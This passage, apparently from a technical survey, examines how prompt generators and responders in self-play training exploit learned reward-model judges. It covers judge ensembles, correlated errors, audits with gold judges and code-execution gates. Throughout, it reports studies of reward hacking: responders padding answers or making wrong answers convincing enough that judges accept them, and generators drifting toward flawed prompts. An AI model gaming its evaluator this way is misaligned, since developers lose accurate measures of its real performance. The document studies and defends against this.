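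Prompt-level bias can undermine these rules if it differs between judges. If one judge scores every answer to a tax question two points below the others, the minimum is just that judge's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a training term that pulls a judge's scores for each pair of answers toward a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses the same correction because these offsets also inflate the standard deviation.

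### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues adapted the gold-judge experiment of Gao and colleagues. They used a gold judge with 7 billion parameters and trained five much smaller reward models on its labels. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

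With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter judges reached gold scores about 30% higher than single judges did on average. With flipped labels, the improvement was about 75%. In those runs, averaging the judges' scores still led to overoptimization, but using the lowest score or the mean minus the variance did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single judge needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With flipped labels, the variance between judges grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the responder trained on the judges' mean score, but rose only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the responder was finding answers that some judges overrated,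 and that the penalty mostly stopped this.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

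The table shows how often best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts beat the starting model's summaries, according to a larger reward model.

| Judges used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One judge (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretrained models | 90.0% |

Ensembles whose judges were pretrained differently also did best in reinforcement learning, but they did not stop the responder from exploiting biases that all the judges shared. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half the responder's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the judges scored general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the judges scored factual accuracy.

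No rule for combining scores can detect an error that every judge makes. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty on examples far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A prompt generator that writes increasingly unusual requests could produce such examples.

### Results since 2025

Using judges from different developers does not reliably prevent exploitation of the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was averaged across four language models: the Qwen model in training and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This reward was smoother than one from a single judge. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that a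 panel of judges from three model families often accepted wrong answers that training had optimized to fool one judge.

Other researchers have built single reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. The model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution of possible rewards instead of one number. When training penalized this uncertainty, the responder improved for more steps than with a standard reward model, but its test performance still fell eventually. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses calibrated uncertainty to reweight the advantages in GRPO and reports less reward hacking than with ordinary GRPO.

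It is hard to tell which of these designs is best. RewardUQ tested two kinds of ensemble and two other methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and none was best in every case. Designs that build on a fixed base model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, which most earlier work had not done. The comparison deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so a design that scored well might still fail under optimization. None of these studies trained a prompt generator.

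### Prompts A and B with five judges

Averaging can correct the ranking of the two prompts introduced earlier, where A's answers differ in quality and B's differ mostly in judge noise. How well it works depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors of any two judges. If k judges each have noise variance s², the noise variance of their mean is

s² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

If the judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five judges' scores cuts the error variance to a fifth. If the judges all make the same errors (ρ = 1), averaging does not reduce the variance. The table gives the expected spread scores for six answers when the generator reward uses the mean of the judges' scores.

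| Judges | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.65 | 3.05 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Five, ρ = 0.39 | 2.59 | 2.19 |
| Five, ρ = 0.67 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Five, ρ = 0.8 | 2.63 | 2.80 |
| (Real spread) | 2.53 | 0.25 |

With five independent judges, prompt A leads prompt B by a wide margin. B regains the lead when the correlation between judges rises above about 0.67. At a correlation of 0.8, adding judges would not help, since B would still lead by 2.73 to 2.62 even with an unlimited number.

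Even with A and B in the right order, B's spread score at ρ = 0.39 is still almost nine times its real spread, and Eva would still draw B 46% of the time from a pool containing only A and B. But the improvement would add up over repeated rounds. If rewrites fully inherited their parents' type, B's share of a large pool would fall from 50% to 16% in ten rounds. With a single judge, it would rise to 81%.

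Taking the minimum of the judges' scores is a worse choice here than taking the mean because it adds more false spread. With five judges whose errors are independent, the noise variance is about 0.45s² for the minimum and 0.20s² for the mean, where s² is the variance of one judge's error. When the generator is rewarded for a low average score, neither rule removes a prompt-level bias that all the judges share.

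### Why judges make the same mistakes

Judges trained on the same comparisons learn from the same wrong labels and have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the people who labelled the data slightly preferred long answers, every judge can learn that preference. Using different seeds only changes how each judge scores answers where the data doesn't settle which is better.

Reward models in an ensemble can also share errors because they share a base model. A reward model's output layer computes its score from the base model's internal representation of the text. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, the ensemble consists of several small networks attached to one frozen base model. If the base model represents a correct answer and a subtly wrong one almost identically, all of those networks will probably give them similar scores.

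The members of an ensemble tend to have more in common when the ensemble takes less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles usually take extra compute to train or run, and that sharing one base model among several output layers reduces it. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable components throughout the model, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only the output layer. Full independence would require pretraining each model separately, which is expensive, and the models would still train on much of the same internet text.

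Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence different developers' models provide. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied, contradicted or left open the second. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

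k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is the same correction as in the variance formula above. For this panel it comes to about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found weaker dependence among ten open-weight judges on a set of preference pairs. Their average error correlation was 0.206, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers had predicted that models from the same family would share more errors than models from different families, but found slightly less overlap within families. In one comparison, two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 across different models. Using judges from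 different developers therefore doesn't guarantee independence, although using copies of one model is probably worse.

For A to rank ahead of B, the panel must be equivalent to at least 1.36 independent judges. Both of these panels easily exceed that, but the requirement depends on how much the quality of A's answers really varies. If training halves the standard deviation of that quality, as in an earlier example, the requirement rises to 5.6 independent judges. However many judges a panel has, it can't be equivalent to more than about 4.9 independent judges at a correlation of 0.206, or 2.6 at 0.391. Ensembles are therefore likely to help less as the responder improves and real differences in quality shrink.

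These correlations are only a rough guide. They describe wrong verdicts across a fixed set of test items, while the formula for spread scores needs the correlation of errors across answers to a single prompt. The judges may also err together much more often on some kinds of prompt than the average correlation suggests, and those prompts keep a high spread score after averaging. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, and finds that a jury keeps the doubts its members share.

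### When pessimism pays the generator

Cautious scoring causes a new problem if the generator and the responder play a zero-sum game, as in the basic form of Language Self-Play. Write μ for the judges' mean score on a prompt, averaged over its answers, and u for their disagreement, measured as a standard deviation. If the responder's reward is μ − u, a zero-sum generator's reward is

−(μ − u) = −μ + u.

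The penalty meant to keep the responder away from doubtful scores has become a bonus for the generator. The next table shows this with invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, μ | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Disagreement, u | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Responder's reward, μ − u | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Zero-sum generator reward, −μ + u | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| Generator reward with its own penalty, −μ − u | −0.65 | −1.00 |

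The zero-sum generator gets a higher reward for B than for A, even though the judges give B's answers a higher average score. If its reward were only −μ, it would get more for A. With a weight of λ on the disagreement, the reward for B is higher once λ exceeds 0.4.

The formula from Hahami and colleagues shows why this happens. Uncertainty lowers their pessimistic score but raises the optimistic version they also derive, β log E[e^(r/β)]. Changing the sign of the pessimistic score gives β log E[e^(−r/β)], which is the optimistic version for a player whose reward is −r. A zero-sum generator with this reward therefore scores higher on prompts whose rewards are uncertain, just as it does on hard prompts. For the generator to be pessimistic too, its reward should be −β log E[e^(r/β)], which is −μ − σ²/(2β) for normally distributed scores.

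Taking the minimum score has the same defect. When the generator's reward is the negative of the lowest score, the generator needs only one judge to score the response too low, and adding judges makes this more likely.

Penalizing disagreement can also distort a spread score. Suppose two answers both have a mean score of 0.6, but the judges disagree by 0.05 on one and by 0.30 on the other. Subtracting the disagreement gives 0.55 and 0.30, which raises the spread from 0 to 0.25. The generator would then get a higher reward for prompts that draw out one conventional answer and one that the judges find hard to score.

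To avoid this, the system can calculate difficulty from the plain mean and subtract a separate penalty:

generator reward = measured difficulty − λ × disagreement.

The responder can keep its own penalty. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.8, the typical disagreement between judges is s√(1 − ρ), or 0.13 for A and 0.54 for B. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers the spread scores from 2.63 and 2.80 to 2.49 and 2.26, so A again scores higher than B. But disagreement measures only the noise that the judges don't share. Once the correlation passes about 0.90, B scores higher again, and at ρ = 1 the penalty is zero for both prompts. A generator trained with this penalty could therefore move toward prompts where all the judges make the same error.

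Some evidence suggests that generators can quickly learn to raise disagreement. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) deliberately rewarded a generator for questions on which several responders gave different answers. Over eight training batches, the disagreement reward rose from 0.609 to 0.718, while a separate reward for one responder's uncertainty stayed near 0.20. The run was short and the disagreement was between responders, so the result doesn't show that a zero-sum generator would learn to exploit disagreement between judges. But it makes the wrong sign on a disagreement penalty harder to dismiss as harmless.

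### When disagreement is useful

A penalty on disagreement can also remove good training prompts. Judges may disagree about a difficult proof because some of them can't follow it, even though the prompt would teach the responder a lot. They may also disagree because people do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assembled four preference datasets in which several people judged each comparison and often disagreed. If people are split over which of two pieces of advice is better, a split between judges may accurately reflect that, and a strong penalty would discourage the generator from asking for advice at all.

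Ideally, the penalty would apply only to doubt that comes from the judges' lack of knowledge, not to real differences in taste. The probabilistic reward model described above estimates both, but an ordinary ensemble's variance doesn't distinguish between them. That variance is also a rough estimate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five judges it has a relative error of about 71%. Averaging over six answers would cut this to about 29% if the errors were independent between answers. A system that picks its prompts from a large pool would still tend to pick some whose disagreement it had underestimated.

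Losing some hard prompts may be acceptable for a small responder, since Xiao and colleagues found that leaving out the lowest-scoring quarter slightly improved training. But judges can also disagree on prompts with high average scores, so that result doesn't show how much this penalty would harm training.

In active learning, by contrast, disagreement is a reason to choose a prompt. The aim is to improve a judge with as few new labels as possible, so the system looks for examples the judge is unsure about. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) applies this to judges that grade the steps of a solution. An ensemble scores unlabelled solutions, the system discards those it scores confidently, and a stronger reasoning model labels the rest. The ensemble then trains on the new labels.

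How to treat disagreement between judges depends on where the label comes from. In active learning, a disputed prompt gets a label from a better source, which can settle the dispute and help correct the judges. In the usual generator loop, the responder trains on the disputed scores themselves. It can therefore make sense to give the same prompt high priority for labelling and a penalty in the generator's reward.

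Disagreement has a mixed record even as a way to choose which data to label. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving reported negative results with reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared uncertainty-based selection of preference data with random selection at the same budget and found random selection hard to beat.

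Developers also reward disagreement deliberately in stress tests, to expose the judge's errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes Adv-RM, which trains a generator to make two reward models disagree while keeping the score from one of them high. The same reward is a fault when a misplaced minus sign introduces it into ordinary training.

A training system could combine the two uses by keeping disputed prompts away from the responder until a better judge has labelled their answers. It would also need to label answers to some prompts on which the judges agree. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, and a system that labelled only disagreements would never find those errors.

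## Auditing the learned judge with a gold judge

Developers need a gold judge to find the errors that all the judges in an ensemble share. The gold judge might be a much stronger language model, a group of people or, for some tasks, an answer key. Gold judges usually cost too much to score every response in training, so developers use them to check a sample.

### Running an audit

Different studies have used parts of the following procedure, which together make a workable audit of a prompt generator:

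1. Sample prompts at random from the generator's current output, both before and after any filter.
2. Add extra prompts from those with the highest generator reward.
3. Have the gold judge score the same responses that the learned judge scored, without seeing those scores or the training round.
4. Do the same for a fixed set of human-written prompts, using the current responder's answers.

The filter matters in the first step because it can make the prompts worse. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 questions from each round of R-Zero, which rewards questions that split the responder's answers. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that R-Zero's filter kept for training, only 27.6% were valid. The filter keeps questions on which the answers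 partly disagree, and flawed questions easily produce such disagreement. This drift was unprompted, since nobody set up the runs to produce bad questions. However, R-Zero has no learned judge.

Oversampling high-reward prompts shows whether the learned judge's errors are concentrated among them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to responses, with one measure that counts failures only where the training reward rates the trained model's output above the earlier model's. Suppose that half of 200 audited prompts come from the top tenth by generator reward and half from the rest, and that the two judges agree on 60% of the first group and 80% of the second. The plain average is 70%, but agreement over the whole pool is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80%, or 78%. If the responder trains only on the top tenth, the relevant figure is 60%. Lower agreement in the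 top tenth would be especially suspicious if the generator is rewarded by spread score, because wide real differences between responses should make the judges agree more often.

In the third step, a gold judge that compares two responses should see them in both orders, since language models often favor a response because of its position. Chu and colleagues did this in their check of J-Zero and dropped the ties. The fourth step helps locate the cause of a problem. If the judges begin to disagree on the human prompts too, the responder has probably learned to exploit the learned judge in general. If they disagree only on generated prompts, the prompts are more likely the cause.

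### Three measurements

**Pair agreement** is the share of prompts on which the gold judge ranks the learned judge's highest-scored response above its lowest-scored one. Guessing gives 50%. With an error-free gold judge, pair agreement would be almost 100% on prompts like A in the earlier examples, where the responses really differ, and about 56% on prompts like B, where most of the difference is judge noise. Self-reward fidelity instead compares verdicts on single answers.

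Pair agreement doesn't detect prompt-level bias, so a judge that scores every tax-law answer 0.4 too low can still agree with the gold judge on every pair. Errors in the gold judge can also make agreement understate a decline in the learned judge's accuracy. If the learned judge picks the better response 80% of the time, the gold judge does so 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of pairs. If the learned judge's accuracy then falls ten points to 70%, agreement falls only eight points, to 66%.

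**Spread correlation** is the rank correlation between the two judges' spread scores across prompts. It is 1 if both judges rank the prompts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the learned judge ranks five prompts from first to fifth, and the gold judge moves the first to fourth place but keeps the others in order, the correlation is 0.4. The correlation is best calculated on the random sample, because prompts picked for high spread scores differ too little on that score to give a meaningful ranking.

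Noise in the gold judge's scores inflates its spread scores. If both judges are noisy on poems, poems will rank high on both lists, and the correlation will be misleadingly high. It is safer to also report the gold gap, which is the gold judge's score for the response the learned judge scores highest minus its score for the one the learned judge scores lowest. If the gold judge's noise is independent of the learned judge's noise, it averages out of this difference. For prompts A and B, the gold gap would average 2.43 and 0.02, the true gaps calculated earlier. If the generator is rewarded for a low average score, the audit should compare the two judges' averages instead.

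**Clarity** is the share of prompts that are clear enough to judge. GPT-5.6-Sol had to attempt each question before placing it in one of six categories: valid, open-ended, ambiguous or incomplete, contradictory, malformed, or impossible to judge reliably. Li and colleagues counted only the first category as valid, which suits mathematics but would reject every request for an essay. An audit of open-ended prompts could also accept the second category. It should report the share of prompts that are impossible to judge reliably separately, because a rise in that share means the prompts are exceeding the gold judge's ability.

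Clarity ratings, like the outside ratings of eva's prompts, don't show whether the learned judge scores the responses accurately. *From Blind Spots to Gains* (2026) ran a similar check on VisPlay, a system that generates questions about images. Three language models from different developers rated 200 examples per iteration for clarity, solvability and correctness on a five-point scale. The average went from 3.74 to 3.75 and then dropped to 3.32, and solvability fell to 2.98. This is another sign of unprompted decline in the questions. An audit of only the first two iterations would have missed it.

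### Harder prompts or worse judging

Suppose that the learned judge's average score falls from one round to the next. The measurements point to different causes.

| What the audit finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gold judge's average falls too, and the other measurements hold steady | Harder prompts |
| The gold judge's average and pair agreement hold steady | Learned judge too harsh on the new prompts |
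| Pair agreement and the gold gap fall, but learned spread scores stay high | More judge noise on the new prompts |
| Clarity falls | Ambiguous or impossible prompts |
| Scores from both judges fall on the human prompts | A worse responder |

Pair agreement alone can't distinguish the first cause from the third. On very hard prompts all the responses may be poor, which leaves little difference to detect, so even a good judge will often pick the wrong one. But an accurate judge's spread score would shrink along with the real spread. When the learned judge's scores are far apart and the gold judge's are almost equal, noise is the better explanation.

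J-Zero is an example of the ambiguity. Chu and colleagues train their judge on pairs in which the responder's answer is labeled better than the prompt generator's. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer was better, and the share of pairs on which it agreed with the label fell from 87.9% to about 66% over ten iterations. They attribute the fall to harder prompts, on which both models write weak answers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Scoring both answers on a common scale would have shown whether the gap in quality shrank. The labels don't come from the learned judge, so the decline isn't direct evidence that its scoring got worse. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, though a fixed test can't show how well it scores answers to the newest prompts.

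*π-Play* (2026) tested a frozen responder on three sets of generated questions from successive stages of training, and the responder's score fell from 57.1 to 45.1. The paper concludes that the questions became harder. The responder can't have got worse, because it was frozen, but flawed questions or wrong reference answers would also lower its score.

Valid questions can also have wrong labels. By the tenth round of R-Zero, 49.0% of a new sample of questions were valid, but among the valid questions with verified answers, the responder's majority answer was right only 2.06% of the time. R-Zero uses that majority answer as the training label, so nearly all of its labels for these questions were wrong. Harder questions may explain part of this, but the responder had also become worse at mathematics, with its average on seven benchmarks falling from 46.2% before training to 34.6%.

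### How many prompts to check

If pair agreement is p₁ in one round and p₂ in another, with n prompts in each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

For a fall from 80% to 70% with 200 prompts per round, the standard error is √(0.37/200), or 4.3 points, so the fall is about 2.3 standard errors. With 128 prompts, the standard error is 5.4 points and the fall is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

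Sampling noise can cause an audit to miss a real ten-point fall. With 200 prompts per round, an audit would detect the fall about 64% of the time, and with 128, about 46%. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 290 prompts per round. Detecting a five-point fall, from 80% to 75%, equally often would take about 1,090.

If the gold judge reverses its verdict on a fifth of the pairs when the two responses are swapped, 200 prompts leave 160 usable pairs, and the ten-point fall is 2.1 standard errors. Comparing the fall with the trend on human prompts adds the sampling error of the human set. With 200 human prompts in each round and steady agreement of 80%, the difference between the two trends is about 1.7 standard errors, though reusing the same human prompts should reduce the error. Spread correlation needs a similar number of prompts, since a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 is about 2.6 standard errors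 with 200 per round.

Detecting a large failure takes far fewer questions. With 200 questions per round, Li and colleagues found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%, a drop of about eight standard errors.

### Cost, frequency and when to stop

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a cheap LLM judge and used a gold judge that cost 20 times as much. Suppose a training round scores six responses to each of 10,000 prompts. At that cost ratio, auditing all six responses to 200 of the prompts would add 40% to the round's judging costs. Auditing only the responses the learned judge scored highest and lowest for each of those prompts would add 13%, and would still measure pair agreement and the gold gap. Auditing an equal number of human prompts as well would double either figure.

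Both judges in that study scored the model's answers every 20 steps on a fixed set of test prompts. In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72% by step 600. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. With a check only at the end, training would have continued hundreds of steps past the best model.

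Yang and colleagues interpret the trends in the scores but not the size of the gap between the judges, because a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve up or down without making it fall. This reasoning holds only if the prompts stay fixed. The gold judge's bias can vary from prompt to prompt, so when a generator changes the prompts, the judge's average score can fall for that reason alone. Trends in average scores are therefore easier to trust on the human prompts than on the generated ones.

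A developer can use the audits to decide when to stop training. Chu and colleagues stopped when the average benchmark score in either of two groups of tasks began to drop, and kept the checkpoint before the decline. This rule is simple, but it stops training only after the responder has got worse, and they used the same benchmarks to report the final results. A rule based on the judge could stop training sooner. For example, the developer could pause when pair agreement on generated prompts falls significantly below its first-round level and a fresh sample confirms the fall, then return to the last checkpoint that passed the audit.

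The second sample prevents many false alarms. If all the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, ten audits would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Requiring confirmation would cut this to about 2.5%. It would also lower the chance of catching a real ten-point fall in any one round, from 64% to about 41% with samples of 200. If the fall continued, later audits could still detect it.

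### A hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a July 2026 study by Chenyu Zhou, avoids most doubts about the gold judge by using an answer key. A Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and judged its own answers. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and kept the key out of the prompts and the training reward. Zhou also made the model reply in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

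Two rounds of training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the full test set of 1,319 problems from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three random seeds. True accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A longer experiment ran for five iterations with three seeds and 128 audited problems per iteration. The pass rate rose to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy showed no statistically significant change. A sample of 128 is slightly too small to detect a ten-point fall in agreement, but it is plenty to detect a gap of around 60 points.

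Before training, the judge's pass rate was already 51 points higher than the actual accuracy, and training widened this gap to 73.5 points. The wrong answers became more convincing. The original judge, kept frozen, accepted 65% of them at first and 89% after training on the 128-problem set. When Zhou ran a control experiment that rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the gap stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the widening.

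If a is true accuracy, F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M is the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

(1 − a)F − aM ≤ 1 − a.

Only wrong answers can pass falsely, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The informative result is how close the gap comes to the bound.

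| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

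TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, is the setting where the model did not exploit the judge. The judge passed slightly fewer answers than were true, and there were few wrong answers to exploit. But low accuracy doesn't guarantee exploitation. With Gemma-3-12B as both responder and judge, accuracy was about 24% in all five runs, but the pass rate rose in only three, by 16 to 21 points.

### Panels and independent answers

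Zhou also had judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, rescore the answers. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training in one run, and 65% on average over three seeds. In the single run, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, but they would have accepted about 497 even if their errors were independent, so dependence explains only part of the failure. The Qwen and Gemma judges each accepted over 90% of wrong answers, so the panel was barely stricter than the Llama judge alone, which accepted 57%.

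The accompanying theory assumes that one shared signal, how plausible an answer looks, drives every judge's verdict. As that signal rises, each judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer, and so does the panel under any voting rule where an extra "accept" vote never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The theorem wouldn't apply if a judge on the panel checked answers in some other way.

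Using the panel's verdict as the training reward was worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge not used in the reward accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% after.

Changing how a judge works helped much more than adding judges. The 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before scoring, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a match. A gold judge can use the same method, but only if it can solve the problem. In a programming test where each judge selected from 16 candidate programs, committing to a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions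 were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can match or test, which rules out essays and advice.

### What the study implies for generated prompts

Zhou trained on existing GSM8K questions and used no prompt generator, so the study measures only how a responder exploits a judge. The limit on the gap still applies to generated prompts, because the gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a generator lowers true accuracy from 80% to 30%, the limit rises from 20 points to 70. Training on hard prompts therefore gives the responder more opportunity to learn wrong answers that the judge accepts.

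Whether the generator gains from this depends on its reward. A reward for low average scores discourages prompts on which wrong answers pass. Under a target band, a prompt with a 94% pass rate earns only 0.12. The errors most useful to the generator are probably those that affect only some answers, as with the Python habit described earlier.

Newly generated prompts have no answer key. An audit can partly make up for this by including generated problems whose answers a program can test, such as coding tasks. This reliably measures the learned judge's errors on those problems, but its errors on open-ended prompts may be different.

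### When the gold judge is wrong too

The gold judge may share the learned judge's biases, in which case mistakes they both make count as agreement. The synthetic gold model that Gao and colleagues used has this weakness, and the 14-billion-parameter judge in Zhou's experiment shows that using a larger model does not fix it.

Human checks of the gold judge are the usual reply. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of how models come to exploit flawed evaluators, compared its model judge's labels with human ones on 100 random examples for each component and data source. It reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

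(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one verdict is very common. The approve-everything judge in an earlier example would have agreed with GPT-5 89.9% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Human checkers make errors too, since people also favor fluent or confident answers. They are most useful when they have time to check facts and don't see either judge's score.

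The gold judge may also fail on strange prompts, which a drifting generator is likely to produce. Yang and colleagues concede that their trends can't rule out that the gold judge's errors change as the responder changes, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied. In a prompt audit, a rising share of "cannot judge" verdicts, or of verdicts that flip when the order of the responses is swapped, would suggest that the gold judge is becoming less reliable.

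People can then handle the difficult cases. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), language models write questions and challenge each other's work, and people rule only on disputed claims that a question is ill-posed or an answer is wrong. People ruled on 61 claims for the 1,897 exchanges in its main analysis. This saves a lot of labor, but people still need to check some undisputed cases, as they do with an ensemble.

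A gold judge stops being an independent check once its verdicts enter the reward. *Questioning the Questions* has a mild form of this problem. It used labels from GPT-5.6-Sol to teach the responder to recognize invalid questions, rewarded the generator using the responder's verdicts, and then used GPT-5.6-Sol again to measure the share of valid questions. That share rose from 88.0% in the first round to at least 94.5% from the fourth round on. Some of the rise may come from the generator learning what GPT-5.6-Sol counts as valid. But some of the improvement was probably real, because the responder's scores on mathematics benchmarks with known answers also rose.

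Training can't directly optimize against an auditor it never uses. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* uses its main judge only for evaluation. This protects the audit only if the auditor doesn't share the weaknesses that training exploits, as Zhou's held-out judge shows. An answer key, a program or a careful human check is therefore a better auditor than another model that scores answers in the same way.

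Choosing a checkpoint by its gold score is itself a weak form of optimization. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each gold score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will overstate true quality by about 3 points on average. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint on a fresh sample of prompts and responses removes this bias.

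## Gates, different generator rewards and better judges

An audit can reveal that a prompt generator is earning reward from judge errors, but developers still have to change the training loop. They can test each prompt before the responder trains on it, reward the generator for something other than a pattern of judge scores, or improve the judge. Each change removes some errors but leaves others that the generator can exploit.

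### A gate that runs the program

A gate is a test that a generated prompt must pass before the responder may train on it. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a gate matters by switching one on and off under several rewards. The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both prompt generator and responder. The generator wrote a short Python program and an input, and the responder predicted what the program would print.

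The gate let a program into the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, any program in a readable format got in.

Pu and colleagues rewarded the responder either for matching the program's real output or for agreement among its own samples. Under the second reward, an answer that 12 of 16 samples share earns 0.75, whether or not it is right. The generator earned 1 minus the responder's pass rate, measured against either the real output or the output the generator had claimed.

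| Generator's reference | Responder's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
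| Real output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In every gated run, the model learned to predict Python output, even when the reward was self-agreement. The ungated runs all ended below 1%, far worse than the untrained model.

The responder collapses under the self-agreement reward because the easiest way to make 16 answers agree is to give the same answer every time. Once they all agree, the reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training no longer corrects the responder. In the ungated runs, the gap between this reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps.

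Comparing answers with real output should have prevented this, but the ungated generator wrote programs that had no single correct output. The results depended on Python's random hash seed, how the computer displayed decimals, or side effects. Suppose a program prints three words in any of six equally likely orders. A responder that understands the program perfectly will match the recorded output only one time in six, so the generator earns a reward of 0.83. As with judge noise, the reward rises when the verdict has little to do with the responder's skill.

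The twin task separates the two explanations. It uses a small invented language with 15 operators and two integer variables, in which every accepted expression evaluates to exactly one integer, so ambiguous programs are impossible. Ungated responders trained on real output stayed near their starting accuracy, while those trained on self-agreement still got worse. With 150 test items per run, the standard error is about 4 points, so the gated runs' gains on this task are fairly weak evidence of learning.

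Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without a gate. That holds for Python, but on the twin task the language itself served as the gate, and a reward based on real output was enough to prevent collapse.

### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

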